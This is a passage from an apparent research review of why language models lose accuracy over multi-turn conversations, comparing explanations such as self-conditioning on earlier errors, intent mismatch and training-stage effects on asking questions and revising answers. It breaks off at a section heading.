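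More discussion does not clear up the confusion either. When the user asked four more pairs of questions about the requirement, accuracy in four small and mid-sized models fell by another 2.72 points after a rejection and 3.50 points after an accepted change.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Past mistakes may also make a model more error-prone in general, even if it doesn't reuse an earlier answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires almost no interpretation. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common words. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

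Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell as the conversation went on. To separate the effect of length from that of past mistakes, the researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as accurate if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, even the very large ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

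Good text prediction can produce this effect by itself. Suppose that 90% of writers make a mistake in 5% of their steps, and the other 10%, who are careless, make a mistake in half of theirs. For an unknown writer, the chance of a mistake in the next step is 9.5%. After one mistake, the writer is more likely than not to be careless, and the chance of another mistake rises to 29%. After two mistakes in a row, it is 46%. A model that has learned to continue text accurately should therefore continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help.

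A habit like this should weaken if training rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Sinha and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models, when they reasoned before answering, did equally well at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' new reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right, or that the models may have been less exposed to their past work because the system removes earlier reasoning from the context.

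Prompting a model to think or check was less effective than this training. Models without the training still became more error-prone after making mistakes, even when prompted to reason step by step. Telling Gemma 3 models to check earlier totals helped at first, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Sinha and colleagues present self-conditioning as a property of current models that further training might change, which fits the weak claim.

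Something similar may happen when agents work on longer tasks. The researchers used another group's notes on failed runs to estimate that 48% of failures in a simulated household, 33% in online shopping and 20% in a test of general assistants resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the notes can't show whether an agent would have succeeded without its first mistake.

The good results for reasoning models seem to conflict with the sharded conversations, in which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as other models. The difference may come from what the earlier replies contain. In the running-total task, each reply is a bare number that can be recomputed from the user's messages and the dictionary. In a sharded conversation, the earlier replies also contain explanations and guesses about what the user wants. The two reasoning models' replies were on average 33% longer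 than the other models' replies. A model that reasons afresh about John's therapy bill can do the arithmetic correctly and still include the insurance if it mistakes its own guess for something the user said.

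## The case that the missing information lies with the user

When the assistant assumed that insurance would cover part of John's physical therapy bill, the user didn't object and went straight on to the price. Many people would take that as agreement. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that misunderstandings like this are the main cause of the multi-turn gap. They say users express only part of what they mean, and models have to guess the rest.

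The researchers consider it rational for a model to guess what the user wants. Training rewards helpfulness, and preference training often penalizes evasive replies, so a model given only part of a task does best to give the answer a typical user would probably want. The guess fails when the actual user wants something else. A short follow-up can mean "yes, go on" or "no, you've misunderstood", and the researchers think models too often interpret it as the first.

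### Understanding the task and solving it

Write $C$ for the conversation so far, $I$ for what the user intends and $R$ for the model's reply. Liu, Zhu and colleagues split the probability of a reply into two parts:

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

$P(I\mid C)$ is the probability that the model interprets the conversation as a request for $I$, which they call inference. $P(R\mid I)$ is the probability that it gives the reply $R$ given that interpretation, which they call execution. They argue that execution stays about the same in conversation, so the drop must come from inference. In their tests, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% on complete single messages and 48.5% in sharded conversations. If it solves 91% of the tasks it interprets correctly and none of the others, it must have interpreted only about 53% of the conversations correctly.

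However, the formula holds only if the rest of the conversation has no effect once the model has settled on a task. Under the commitment explanation, earlier replies still affect the model's work after that point. A model could understand that Jay's snowballs melt and still copy a line of working from its earlier answer of "3 hours". The formula has no term for the influence of earlier replies on execution, so this error would count as a misunderstanding. The formula therefore can't show that inference is the cause.

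### What is missing at each turn

The claim that larger models can't solve the problem rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a given conversation, the uncertainty about the user's intent is

$$H=-\sum_I P(I\mid C)\log_2 P(I\mid C)$$

Here $P(I\mid C)$ must mean the share of users who have conversation $C$ and intend $I$, among all users who have that conversation, regardless of the probability the model assigns to $I$. Averaging $H$ over conversations gives the conditional entropy $H(I\mid C)$.

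Suppose 70% of people who give the first four pieces of the snowball problem have nothing to add, and 30% are about to mention melting. The uncertainty is 0.88 bits, and a model that has to answer at this point can be right at most 70% of the time. A larger model might estimate the 70% more accurately, but it can't determine which kind of user it has. Liu, Zhu and colleagues add that a larger model may fit the average user more closely, which makes it more confidently wrong about everyone else.

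This argument holds for the early turns. Jay's first message contains no numbers, so the assistant would have to invent any figure it gave. After the fourth, "3 hours" follows from everything the user has said, and even a perfect reader could only give that answer, state its assumptions or ask whether anything slows Jay down. But the fifth message mentions the melting, and from then on only "5 hours" fits. Almost no uncertainty remains at that turn, yet that is when the assistant fails to recover.

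The assistant's own replies can't bring the uncertainty back. Write $U$ for the user's messages and $A$ for the assistant's replies. Extra evidence never increases conditional entropy:

$$H(I\mid U,A)\le H(I\mid U)$$

Models do almost as well when given the same pieces in one message (CONCAT), so $U$ nearly always contains enough information to identify the task. The complete conversation must therefore contain enough too. A model may still interpret it badly, but a lack of information wouldn't prevent a better model from interpreting it well.

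Liu, Zhu and colleagues write that in sharded conversations the model "usually has access to the raw information", which comes close to conceding that the information is not missing. They attribute the failure to the model not knowing how the user wants the information applied. This claim about interpretation is much more plausible than the claim that the information is absent.

A test with document search supports the same conclusion. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* used a search system that supplied passages at each turn to help the model answer factual questions. In pairs of runs where both the single question and the sharded conversation had retrieved every passage needed, the sharded runs still scored 11.6 F1 points lower. Some of that loss may have occurred because the model replied using only the dialogue and the latest passages, so it no longer had those found earlier.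 That probably affected a minority of cases, because the final search alone found 51.3% of the needed passages on average, compared with 55.8% for all turns together.

### The Mediator

Liu, Zhu and colleagues also built a system to repair the misunderstanding, which works as follows:

1. They choose five instances of each task and pair a conversation in which the model failed with the single message on which it succeeded.
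2. A language model called the Refiner compares the pairs and writes a short list of rules for working out what users want.
3. In a new conversation, another language model, the Mediator, reads the transcript and the rules and writes one complete request in the user's voice.
4. The assistant answers the rewritten request.

They tested it on the four pass-or-fail Laban tasks. They also put the pieces in a logical order, in case a jumbled order was confusing the models. The gap remained, so the order was not the main problem. The table shows average scores over five runs.

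| Model | One message | Sharded | Sharded, with Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on one message, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The Mediator closed roughly 60% of the gap for each model. Tool calls improved most, by 40 to 46 points, and results became more consistent from run to run. Two simpler remedies helped much less on GPT-4o-mini. A summary of the conversation gave an average of 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores facts from a conversation and looks them up later, gave 56.5. The researchers conclude that the models' problem is not forgetting.

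These are large gains, but they count against the entropy argument. The Mediator has only the transcript and some general rules, so it can't supply a fact that the user never gave. Whenever it writes a correct request, the transcript must have contained what the assistant needed.

The gains also provide little evidence about individual users. The system is meant to learn one person's habits of expression from past conversations, but in the experiment the same program played every user. The published example rules are general, and the first is for the Mediator to collect the facts that the user provided and ignore the AI's responses. One would also recommend this to a model that commits too strongly to its own answers.

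The assistant also receives the rewritten request in place of the conversation, so it no longer sees its earlier replies. The improvement could come mostly from removing those replies rather than from understanding the user better. CONCAT also removes them, but without interpreting what the user said, and Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini averaged 84.4 with it on the same four tasks, more than ten points above its score with the Mediator. The two experiments were not identical, and a real system would first have to pick out the user's facts from the transcript. But if hidden intentions were the main obstacle, a plain list of the user's statements shouldn't work this well.

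### The 60% figure

Liu, Zhu and colleagues reanalyse the Laban results and report that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their single-message score, which they take as evidence that scale doesn't help. The 60% figure is almost certainly a misreading. The last column of the main results table in the Laban paper lists percentages between 50.5 and 66.1, which the caption describes as performance drops, but they are the share of the single-message score that each model kept.

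GPT-4.1's sharded scores on the six tasks are 75%, 49%, 66%, 52%, 77% and 50% of its FULL scores. These average 61.8%, the number printed in the column. The column averages 61% over all 15 models, so the average loss is 39%, as Laban and colleagues state in their text. The losses in the Mediator experiment are also well below 60%, at 38% for GPT-4o-mini, 47% for GPT-5.2 and 36% for DeepSeek.

The main point still holds with the corrected number, since stronger models in that experiment did lose about as much as weaker ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain this by a shared picture of the average user, which all models learn from similar training data. But similar training could just as easily give models a shared habit of sticking to earlier answers, or too little practice at revising them, and either could also explain the similar losses.

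The loss also varies between models in newer tests. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma-4-31B on complete questions, but the two scored the same in conversation because Gemma lost only 0.7 points on average. Gemma became much less consistent between runs, but no model could have kept nearly all of its score if the conversations had lacked the necessary information.

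### A user who never objects

A better argument for intent mismatch is based on how the simulated user behaves. In Intent-Eval, Chen, Chen and colleagues use a prompt adapted from the Laban experiment. The prompt describes the user as "inherently lazy", forbids questions and tells the simulator to ignore anything the assistant has calculated or guessed.

When people talk, passing over a stated assumption usually means accepting it. That isn't so in the Laban experiment, where the conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, so any further message after an answer shows that the answer was wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues give, as one example of a rule, that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. That is true of the simulated user, but real users often move on after a good answer without saying they approve. An assistant that doesn't know the rule is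 missing information about the user's meaning that no message states.

This could explain failures like John's insurance, in which the wrong assumption survives because nothing contradicts it. It explains Jay's snowballs poorly, because there the last message bears directly on the answer. Clear objections may not be enough either. Intent-Eval includes users who tell the assistant outright to ignore a suggestion, and accuracy still falls. Those users are withdrawing their own suggestions, though, and a model might respond better to a correction of its own mistake. A test could have the simulated user say "there's no insurance" or just "that's wrong" after a bad answer, with the facts and their order unchanged.

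Outright errors by the simulator matter less. They were rare overall, and Laban and colleagues found none that invalidated a conversation about database queries or tool calls. Models still lost more than half their score on database queries, so simulator errors can't explain that drop.

The larger distortion may be that the simulated user eventually gives every detail. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues, who hired people to convey complete instructions through a chat interface. The participants gave the entire instruction only 34% of the time. In the other conversations some detail was still missing at the end, so the entropy argument applies to the final answer too. Better handling of the conversation cannot recover a fact the user never gives, so the assistant has to ask for it or state an assumption.

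The benchmark thus leaves out the conversations in which missing information would matter most. More realistic simulated users might bring them in. The MIMESIS project trains simulators on real conversations, whereas the Laban experiment and Intent-Eval instruct a general-purpose model to play the user. Running the sharded tasks with a trained simulator would show how much of the gap depends on the simulated user being unusually passive and unusually thorough.

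### Failures with real users

Studies of real conversations are fewer, and they are harder to interpret because they lack a single-message version of each task for comparison. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) had 14 healthcare professionals question a database through GPT-5.4. The researchers judged the queries from 57 multi-turn sessions against the whole preceding dialogue. About a quarter of the incorrect turns involved an error carried over from earlier in the conversation. Others came from misreading the database, such as reversing the meaning of a field that records whether something was administered.

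That quarter is far below the 70–90% in the study of contextual inertia, probably in part because that study left out hard tasks, which real users ask for help with.

A larger sample comes from Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, a Chinese benchmark based on failures of a widely used chatbot. The researchers reviewed real conversations and identified six recurring ways in which the model lost track:

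- forgetting a constraint that the user mentioned in passing
- failing to carry out a long list of accumulated requirements
- using a value that the user had since changed
- picking the wrong object from several similar ones
- acting before an agreed condition was met
- misreading a reference to something much earlier

They then checked how common these six types were in 1,875 other conversations, each with at least four user messages. They labelled the most serious failure in each conversation with help from a language model. They found a substantive problem in 1,354 conversations, and 643 of those (47.5%) matched one of the six types. Most of the rest involved invented facts, failed tools, lack of expertise or wrongly refused requests.

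In these six types, the assistant generally fails to use information the user has already given. Such failures therefore happen outside simulations and are not rare among reported problems. The audit can't show how common they are in general use, because its conversations came from a pool already filtered for likely problems. It also didn't count how often users left something out, so it can't show how missing information ranks against the other causes.

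The benchmark excludes missing information by design. Ye and colleagues wrote 209 tasks in which the dialogue, sometimes combined with outside knowledge, determines a single correct answer. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the sofa in the second turn, then in the forty-fifth asks for flower recommendations and suggests lilies, which are toxic to cats. Grok 4.5 recalled the cat and identified lilies as toxic, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats. The best model overall, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The tasks are hard, but without single-message versions it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation.

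In some of the tasks, the user's meaning is also debatable. In a customer service task, the user asks "Does it still go that way?" shortly after discussing one kind of ticket, but the correct answer concerns a different kind, discussed about a dozen turns earlier. A human colleague might well misunderstand this too, or ask which ticket the user meant. The intent-mismatch argument seems right here, because a wrong answer is as much evidence of an unclear question as of a flaw in the model.

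### A possible ceiling in the database scores

Information may also be missing because a benchmark's scoring requires something that the conversation doesn't make clear. Intent-Eval may have this problem, since five very different models each solved 45 or 46 of its 107 database tasks in conversation.

The models may be failing the same tasks because of how the tasks are worded or scored. A query passes only if it returns the same result as the reference query. One that finds the right cities but adds a column of employee counts would fail, although many users would be happy with it. Such extras could be more common in conversation, because a model may add a column early on and never remove it.

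Strict scoring has caused errors elsewhere in these tasks. *MT-OSC* (2026), which uses the Laban material, found that the original scoring of mathematics problems sometimes rejected correct answers, particularly when the number wasn't at the end of the response. *MAIGO* (2026), a training study on similar tasks, notes that a model has to solve the problem and give its answer in the expected format. If models depart from the format more often in conversation, some of the multi-turn gap comes from formatting errors.

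Several results count against a fixed ceiling, however:

- **The wording:** In the Laban experiment, from which Intent-Eval took its tasks, the 15 models averaged 88% on database queries with the original message, 81% with the pieces joined together and 36% in sharded conversations. Rewording therefore cost about 7 points, and the conversation a further 45.
- **Other conditions:** GPT-5.6-Luna solved 48.6% of the database tasks when the user proposed a change and accepted it, which is above the apparent limit.
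- **Training:** With the training method that Chen, Chen and colleagues propose, Gemma 4 rose from 42.1% to 64.5%.

There could still be a less strict limit at a higher score. The Mediator brought its three models to between 64.5% and 67.3% on database queries, close to Gemma's score after training, though the methods and models differed. Perhaps a third of the tasks contain some detail that models find only in the original wording, or the similar scores may be a coincidence. To find out, researchers could list the tasks that all five models failed, run them with the pieces joined in one message under the same scoring, and have a database expert judge the rejected queries. Tasks that models pass in this form but fail in conversation would be genuine multi-turn failures. If the expert accepts many of the rejected queries, the scoring has exaggerated the gap.

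## Comparing base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers train an assistant in stages, so researchers can compare a model with its earlier versions. If preference training discourages questions, a model should ask fewer of them after that stage. If the base model already fails in the same way, the failure did not originate in a later stage, though a later stage may make it worse. The five explanations differ on the stage at which each failure should appear or grow.

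| Explanation | Failure to ask | Failure to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding one reply at a time | Preference training | No particular stage |
| Too few conversations | Pretraining or SFT, wherever examples are lacking | Pretraining or SFT, wherever examples are lacking |
| Poor use of long contexts | No prediction | Pretraining |
| Commitment to earlier answers | No prediction | Pretraining if unavoidable, any stage if learned |
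| Information that users never supply | No prediction | All stages equally |

Comparing training stages gives only rough evidence about causes, because a new stage usually changes both the training examples and the method. Researchers have also measured how often models ask questions and repeat answers at each stage, but not the multi-turn gap.

### Grounding acts during fine-tuning and DPO

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues ran the most direct test of preference training, following one model through two stages. First, in the experiment mentioned earlier, they fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on UltraChat and saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They then trained the checkpoint that agreed best with human experts with DPO on UltraFeedback, and saved ten more. Each checkpoint wrote the supporter's turns in the same 100 emotional support conversations as GPT-3.5.

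The researchers measured whether the model used each act at the same points as the human supporter, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of turns on which both use the act or both don't, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance. For example, the fine-tuned Mistral asked follow-up questions in 20.0% of its turns and the human supporters in 27.9% of theirs. By chance, they would have matched on 63% of turns. They actually matched on about 70%, so κ is 0.18, or 18 on the researchers' 100-point scale.

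Agreement showed no trend during SFT but fell for all three acts during DPO. The correlation between training steps and κ was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions. These correlations measure how steadily agreement fell, not how far.

The researchers also tested Archangel, a set of models that another group had trained from Llama 7B on real human preferences. Some used DPO and others used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Compared with SFT alone, both methods lowered κ by roughly 40% on average. The table shows how often each model used each act, with κ in brackets. The human κ comes from a separate test in which two therapists continued the same conversations.

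| Writer | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% (36) | 12.9% (30) | 3.1% (48) |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0% (18) | 12.1% (27) | 0.5% (12) |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0% (15) | 19.1% (19) | 0.9% (10) |
| Llama, base | 15.6% (18) | 15.3% (23) | 3.0% (14) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2% (19) | 16.7% (29) | 2.2% (14) |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2% (12) | 16.1% (18) | 2.1% (5) |
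| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1% (13) | 14.1% (20) | 2.6% (7) |

The models were already bad at timing their questions before preference training. Mistral's κ for follow-up questions was 18 after SFT, half the human level, and DPO lowered it by only 3 more points. For all three acts, the drop from SFT to DPO is smaller than the margin of error on the SFT figure. The main evidence that DPO does harm is therefore the trend across checkpoints, which all come from one training run. DPO also started from the best of ten SFT checkpoints, and some of that checkpoint's lead was probably luck, so the comparison exaggerates the drop.

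DPO didn't reduce Mistral's overall use of grounding acts, either. The share of turns with one rose from about 33% to 36% because the model gave many more acknowledgements. Follow-up questions fell by a fifth in Mistral and a quarter in Llama, which fits the argument about rewarding one reply at a time, but this drop is much smaller than the one from 20% to 3% in the earlier worked example. Clarifying questions were too rare to support a conclusion. The conversations contain roughly 1,100 supporter turns, so Mistral's rates of 0.5% and 0.9% represent about five and ten questions.

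The Llama results include a base model, which is rarely measured. It asked clarifying questions about as often as people did, though seldom in the same places. But it asked follow-up questions in only 15.6% of turns, 12 points below the human rate. After DPO, the gap was nearly 17 points, so preference training worsened a problem in this model that was already about three-quarters as large before any assistant training. A 7-billion-parameter base model from 2023 is weak at conversation in many ways, and a larger one might do better.

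Instructions can more easily change how often a model asks questions than when it asks them. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to use all three acts carefully, its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of turns, well above the human rate. Its agreement with humans on when to ask them also improved, from a κ of 12 to 26. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2% of turns, but their timing matched that of humans no better than chance.

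### Missing information and supervised fine-tuning

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle requests with a missing fact, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the user hasn't stated it. They counted asking for the missing fact, pointing out the gap and saying "I don't know" as abstention. They compared a Llama 3.1 base model with Tülu 3, a public series of checkpoints that other researchers had trained from that base model by SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

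For most kinds of unanswerable question, such as those with a false premise, SFT and DPO made the model abstain more often. But when the context lacked a needed fact, abstention dropped sharply during SFT and was below the base model's level at the end of training. The pattern was similar in the 70-billion-parameter versions. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contain too few prompts with missing context. The drop came before any training on preference comparisons, which supports their explanation.

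Some of the base model's abstentions may have been accidental, though. A model that only continues text may drift off topic without answering, and a judge could easily count this as abstention. The judge was a small Llama model that matched human labels 88% of the time on replies from two assistants, but that check doesn't show how well it labels a base model's text. If some abstentions were accidental, SFT removed less real caution than the drop suggests.

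The last stage, verifiable-reward training, also made the model abstain less often. It rewards the model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for following instructions that a program can check. If every training problem has an answer, the model never gets a reward for saying that a fact is missing.

### Repeated answers after single-turn reinforcement learning

Verifiable-reward training usually gives a model one attempt at a problem that is complete from the start, so the model doesn't practice revising its answer after a user's reply. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave such a model further attempts, with the user telling it only to try again after each wrong answer. They counted how many of its answers were new to the conversation.

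| Model | Reinforcement learning method | New answers before | New answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

(DAPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO are related methods that score several attempts at a problem against one another.)

The "before" models are base models, so the table compares pretraining alone with pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. The share of new answers fell in every case, by 6 to 23 points. But the two smallest models mostly failed to produce new answers even before reinforcement learning, so it can't be the only source of repetition.

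New answers aren't necessarily better, since random guessing also produces many of them. But one of the paper's examples suggests that the model lost something useful in training. The problem was to find a missing number in a repeating code that assigns values to letters. Before reinforcement learning, the model tried several values and worked out that the code repeats every eight letters, though it never reached the right answer. After single-turn training, it gave the same mistaken derivation five times.

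Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which the researchers trained themselves, behaved the same way. In about 70% of the cases it failed, it gave exactly the same answer on all five turns.

### Why a confident model repeats itself

Liu, Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the repetition. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a question. If it draws two answers independently, the probability that they match is

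$$\sum_y q(y)^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[q(y)\big]$$

The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

$$\log\mathbb{E}\big[q(y)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y)\big]=-H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers, this time with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the bound:

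$$P(\text{two answers match})\ge e^{-H}$$

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, which lowers the entropy $H$ and raises the lower bound on how often two answers match. With $H=0.3$, two answers match at least 74% of the time. A model that gives one answer with probability 0.91 and another with probability 0.09 has about this entropy. Two of its answers match 84% of the time, and five all match 62% of the time.

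The bound assumes that the model ignores feedback, drawing every answer from the same distribution whatever the user has said in between. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification and justify it on the grounds that single-turn training doesn't guarantee multi-turn ability. But ignoring feedback is a large part of what needs explaining. A model with low entropy on the first turn can still give "3 hours" a probability of 0.91 at first and 0.01 after the user rejects it. The bound therefore explains why a model that ignores feedback repeats itself more as it becomes more confident, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes a model ignore feedback.

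### Whether training with "try again" helps

If a lack of practice causes the repetition, practice should reduce it. Liu, Wang and colleagues let the model answer up to five times during training, with a message to try again after each wrong answer. A correct answer earned less the later it came, and repeated answers carried a penalty.

The reported success rate after multi-turn training was up to 14% higher than after single-turn training. On the mathematics problems used for training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's five-turn success rate was 52.3% before reinforcement learning, 79.7% after single-turn training and 88.5% after five-turn training. The other four trained models gained 5 to 11 points when trained on five turns instead of one. The share of new answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training, although the penalty directly encouraged new answers.

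Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same 3-billion-parameter model. They trained it with GRPO on school mathematics problems, either with one attempt or with several. When an answer was wrong, the model received a message that it was incorrect or badly formatted and should try again. They tried three versions of the multi-turn training:

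- The model learned from all its replies in a conversation, with a reward of 1 if the last one was correct.
- The model learned only from the last reply, with the same reward.
- The model learned from all its replies, but the reward for a correct answer on turn $t$ was $1/\log_2(t+1)$. This is 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.32 on the eighth.

They then tested every model on 1,319 problems in two ways, with up to eight turns of feedback and with eight separate attempts. With feedback, the single-turn model did about as well as the multi-turn ones. On separate attempts, models from the first two kinds of multi-turn training did clearly worse than the single-turn model. The third kind, which rewards early success, produced a model that did about as well as the single-turn one.

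The researchers also object that the earlier study gave the multi-turn model five attempts with feedback but the single-turn model five independent attempts. Feedback rules out answers that have already failed, so it gives an advantage regardless of training. This is a fair criticism of the headline 14%, but Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested both models with five turns of feedback, and multi-turn training still led by more than 6% at its best.

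The choice of problems explains part of the disagreement. School mathematics problems leave little room for improvement. In the first study, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 93.0% on them after single-turn training and 95.3% after multi-turn training. This gain was much smaller than the one on the harder set.

The second study's results also fit the idea that single-turn models revise poorly. Liu, Song and colleagues set the temperature to zero for testing, so eight separate attempts at a problem should be almost identical. The single-turn model scored about the same on these as it did over eight turns of feedback, so it seems to have solved few of the problems it had missed, even after being told repeatedly that its answer was wrong. The first two kinds of multi-turn model started with lower scores than the single-turn model and finished with about the same, so they corrected more of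 their mistakes. Their training apparently made them better at using further attempts but less likely to get the answer right the first time.

Neither study measures the multi-turn gap. In both, the first message contains the whole problem, and later ones add only that the answer was wrong. Liu, Song and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks of this kind, and say that earlier turns matter much more when information is incomplete. In a sharded conversation, the user supplies a new fact without saying that the answer is wrong, and a model could be good at one kind of revision and bad at the other.

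### Reasoning models in sharded conversations

Reasoning models are a useful test because much of their training rewards solving problems correctly, and they can reconsider before each reply. In the Laban experiment, they still did only about as well as other models. Averaged over the six tasks, o3 kept 64.1% of its single-message score and DeepSeek-R1 kept 60.8%, compared with an average of 61% across all 15 models.

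| Task | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 86.4 → 53.0 | 99.4 → 70.9 | 96.6 → 72.6 |
| Database queries | 92.0 → 35.4 | 92.1 → 31.5 | 93.0 → 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 89.8 → 60.2 | 97.0 → 47.5 | 94.7 → 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 81.6 → 63.1 | 95.5 → 67.3 | 91.7 → 70.7 |

GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before replying, had the highest sharded score of the three on all four tasks. Laban and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning does not by itself help a model manage a conversation. They suspect that reasoning models' longer replies leave more of their own assumptions in the conversation history.

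This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The experiment didn't include versions of o3 or DeepSeek-R1 without that training, and those versions might have lost even more. Both models also date from early 2025. A later model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, lost 36% of its score in the Mediator experiment, very similar to o3's loss, but it was tested on only four tasks.

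### Reasoning models and missing facts

Comparing reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from gives a clearer picture of failure to ask. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such pairs and found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training covers best. Raising the reasoning budget of one of the models from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096 made its answers more accurate, but abstention stayed the same on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another.

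Both models had learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own. Rewards may have shaped the original reasoning, but supervised examples were enough to pass on the habit, so it is difficult to attribute the drop to rewards alone.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with pairs from six model families. They warned the models in the prompt that a task might lack information, in which case the model should say so and stop. The reasoning models were still less reliable at declining to answer unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones. The instruction-tuned versions were more reliable at declining than at solving, mainly because of four of the six pairs.

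The reasoning models usually detected the problem. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that a model identified the missing information within about the first quarter of its reasoning, yet often continued and then answered anyway. In the earlier study, too, the reasoning contained doubts that the final answer left out. Su and Cardie similarly found that models can recognise an ambiguous question without asking about it. The weakness seems to be that models don't act on what they detect, and training can reduce it. When the researchers rewarded models for stopping once they had identified the missing information, abstention improved by 14.7% on average.

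People did much better on a small sample of the same questions. Every reasoning model was worse than the 83 participants at recognising the unanswerable ones. However, the participants had seen an example of each type and chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free replies. The difference may be smaller when people aren't specifically looking for gaps.

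### Reasoning switched on and off

Many recent models let the user turn reasoning on or off, which allows a better comparison than using separately trained models. Ye and colleagues tested five models both ways on their Chinese benchmark of long conversations. Reasoning raised every model's overall score, by 7.1 to 14.0 points. The gains differ greatly between the six task types, as these averages of the published scores show.

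| What the task requires | Average gain from reasoning | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the right object from several similar ones | 20.5 | 17.6 to 23.5 |
| Remembering a constraint mentioned in passing | 18.1 | 13.1 to 21.0 |
| Carrying out a long list of requirements | 13.1 | 3.2 to 22.0 |
| Understanding a reference to something much earlier | 7.3 | 3.6 to 12.5 |
| Using the latest version of values that have changed | 3.2 | −9.4 to 10.3 |
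| Waiting until an agreed condition is met | 0.9 | −1.4 to 2.6 |

Reasoning helps most when the model has to search a long conversation for the right detail. It helps least with replacing outdated values and holding back from answering, the two tasks closest to the failures in sharded conversations. Kimi K2.5 scored 9.4 points lower on changed values with reasoning on. Reasoning may therefore help an assistant find the remark about melting snowballs but hardly help it wait for that remark before answering.

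Some of the gain may come from better problem-solving. If reasoning raised scores on single messages by the same amount, the multi-turn gap would be unchanged, but this benchmark can't show whether that happened.

Reasoning helped less in other tests. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that combines several conversation benchmarks, it slightly raised the average score for both models tested. But on Multi-IF, which checks whether a model follows instructions over several turns, the Qwen model's score fell from 67.21 to 51.46 with reasoning. The limit of 4,096 tokens per turn may have contributed, since long reasoning can leave too little room for the reply. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), which measures how pleasant a conversation is, found almost no change in subjective quality when Gemma 4 models reasoned.

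Turning reasoning off may not remove it completely. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that keep reasoning when told not to, for instance by working through the problem in the visible reply. If the "off" condition still contains some reasoning, these comparisons understate the effect of reasoning.

No published study appears to report sharded scores with reasoning on and off, although the test would be easy to run. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) already uses sharded mathematics and code tasks with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. Running both settings on the single-message and sharded versions would show whether reasoning narrows the gap between the two versions or only raises both scores.

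### The missing test of a base model

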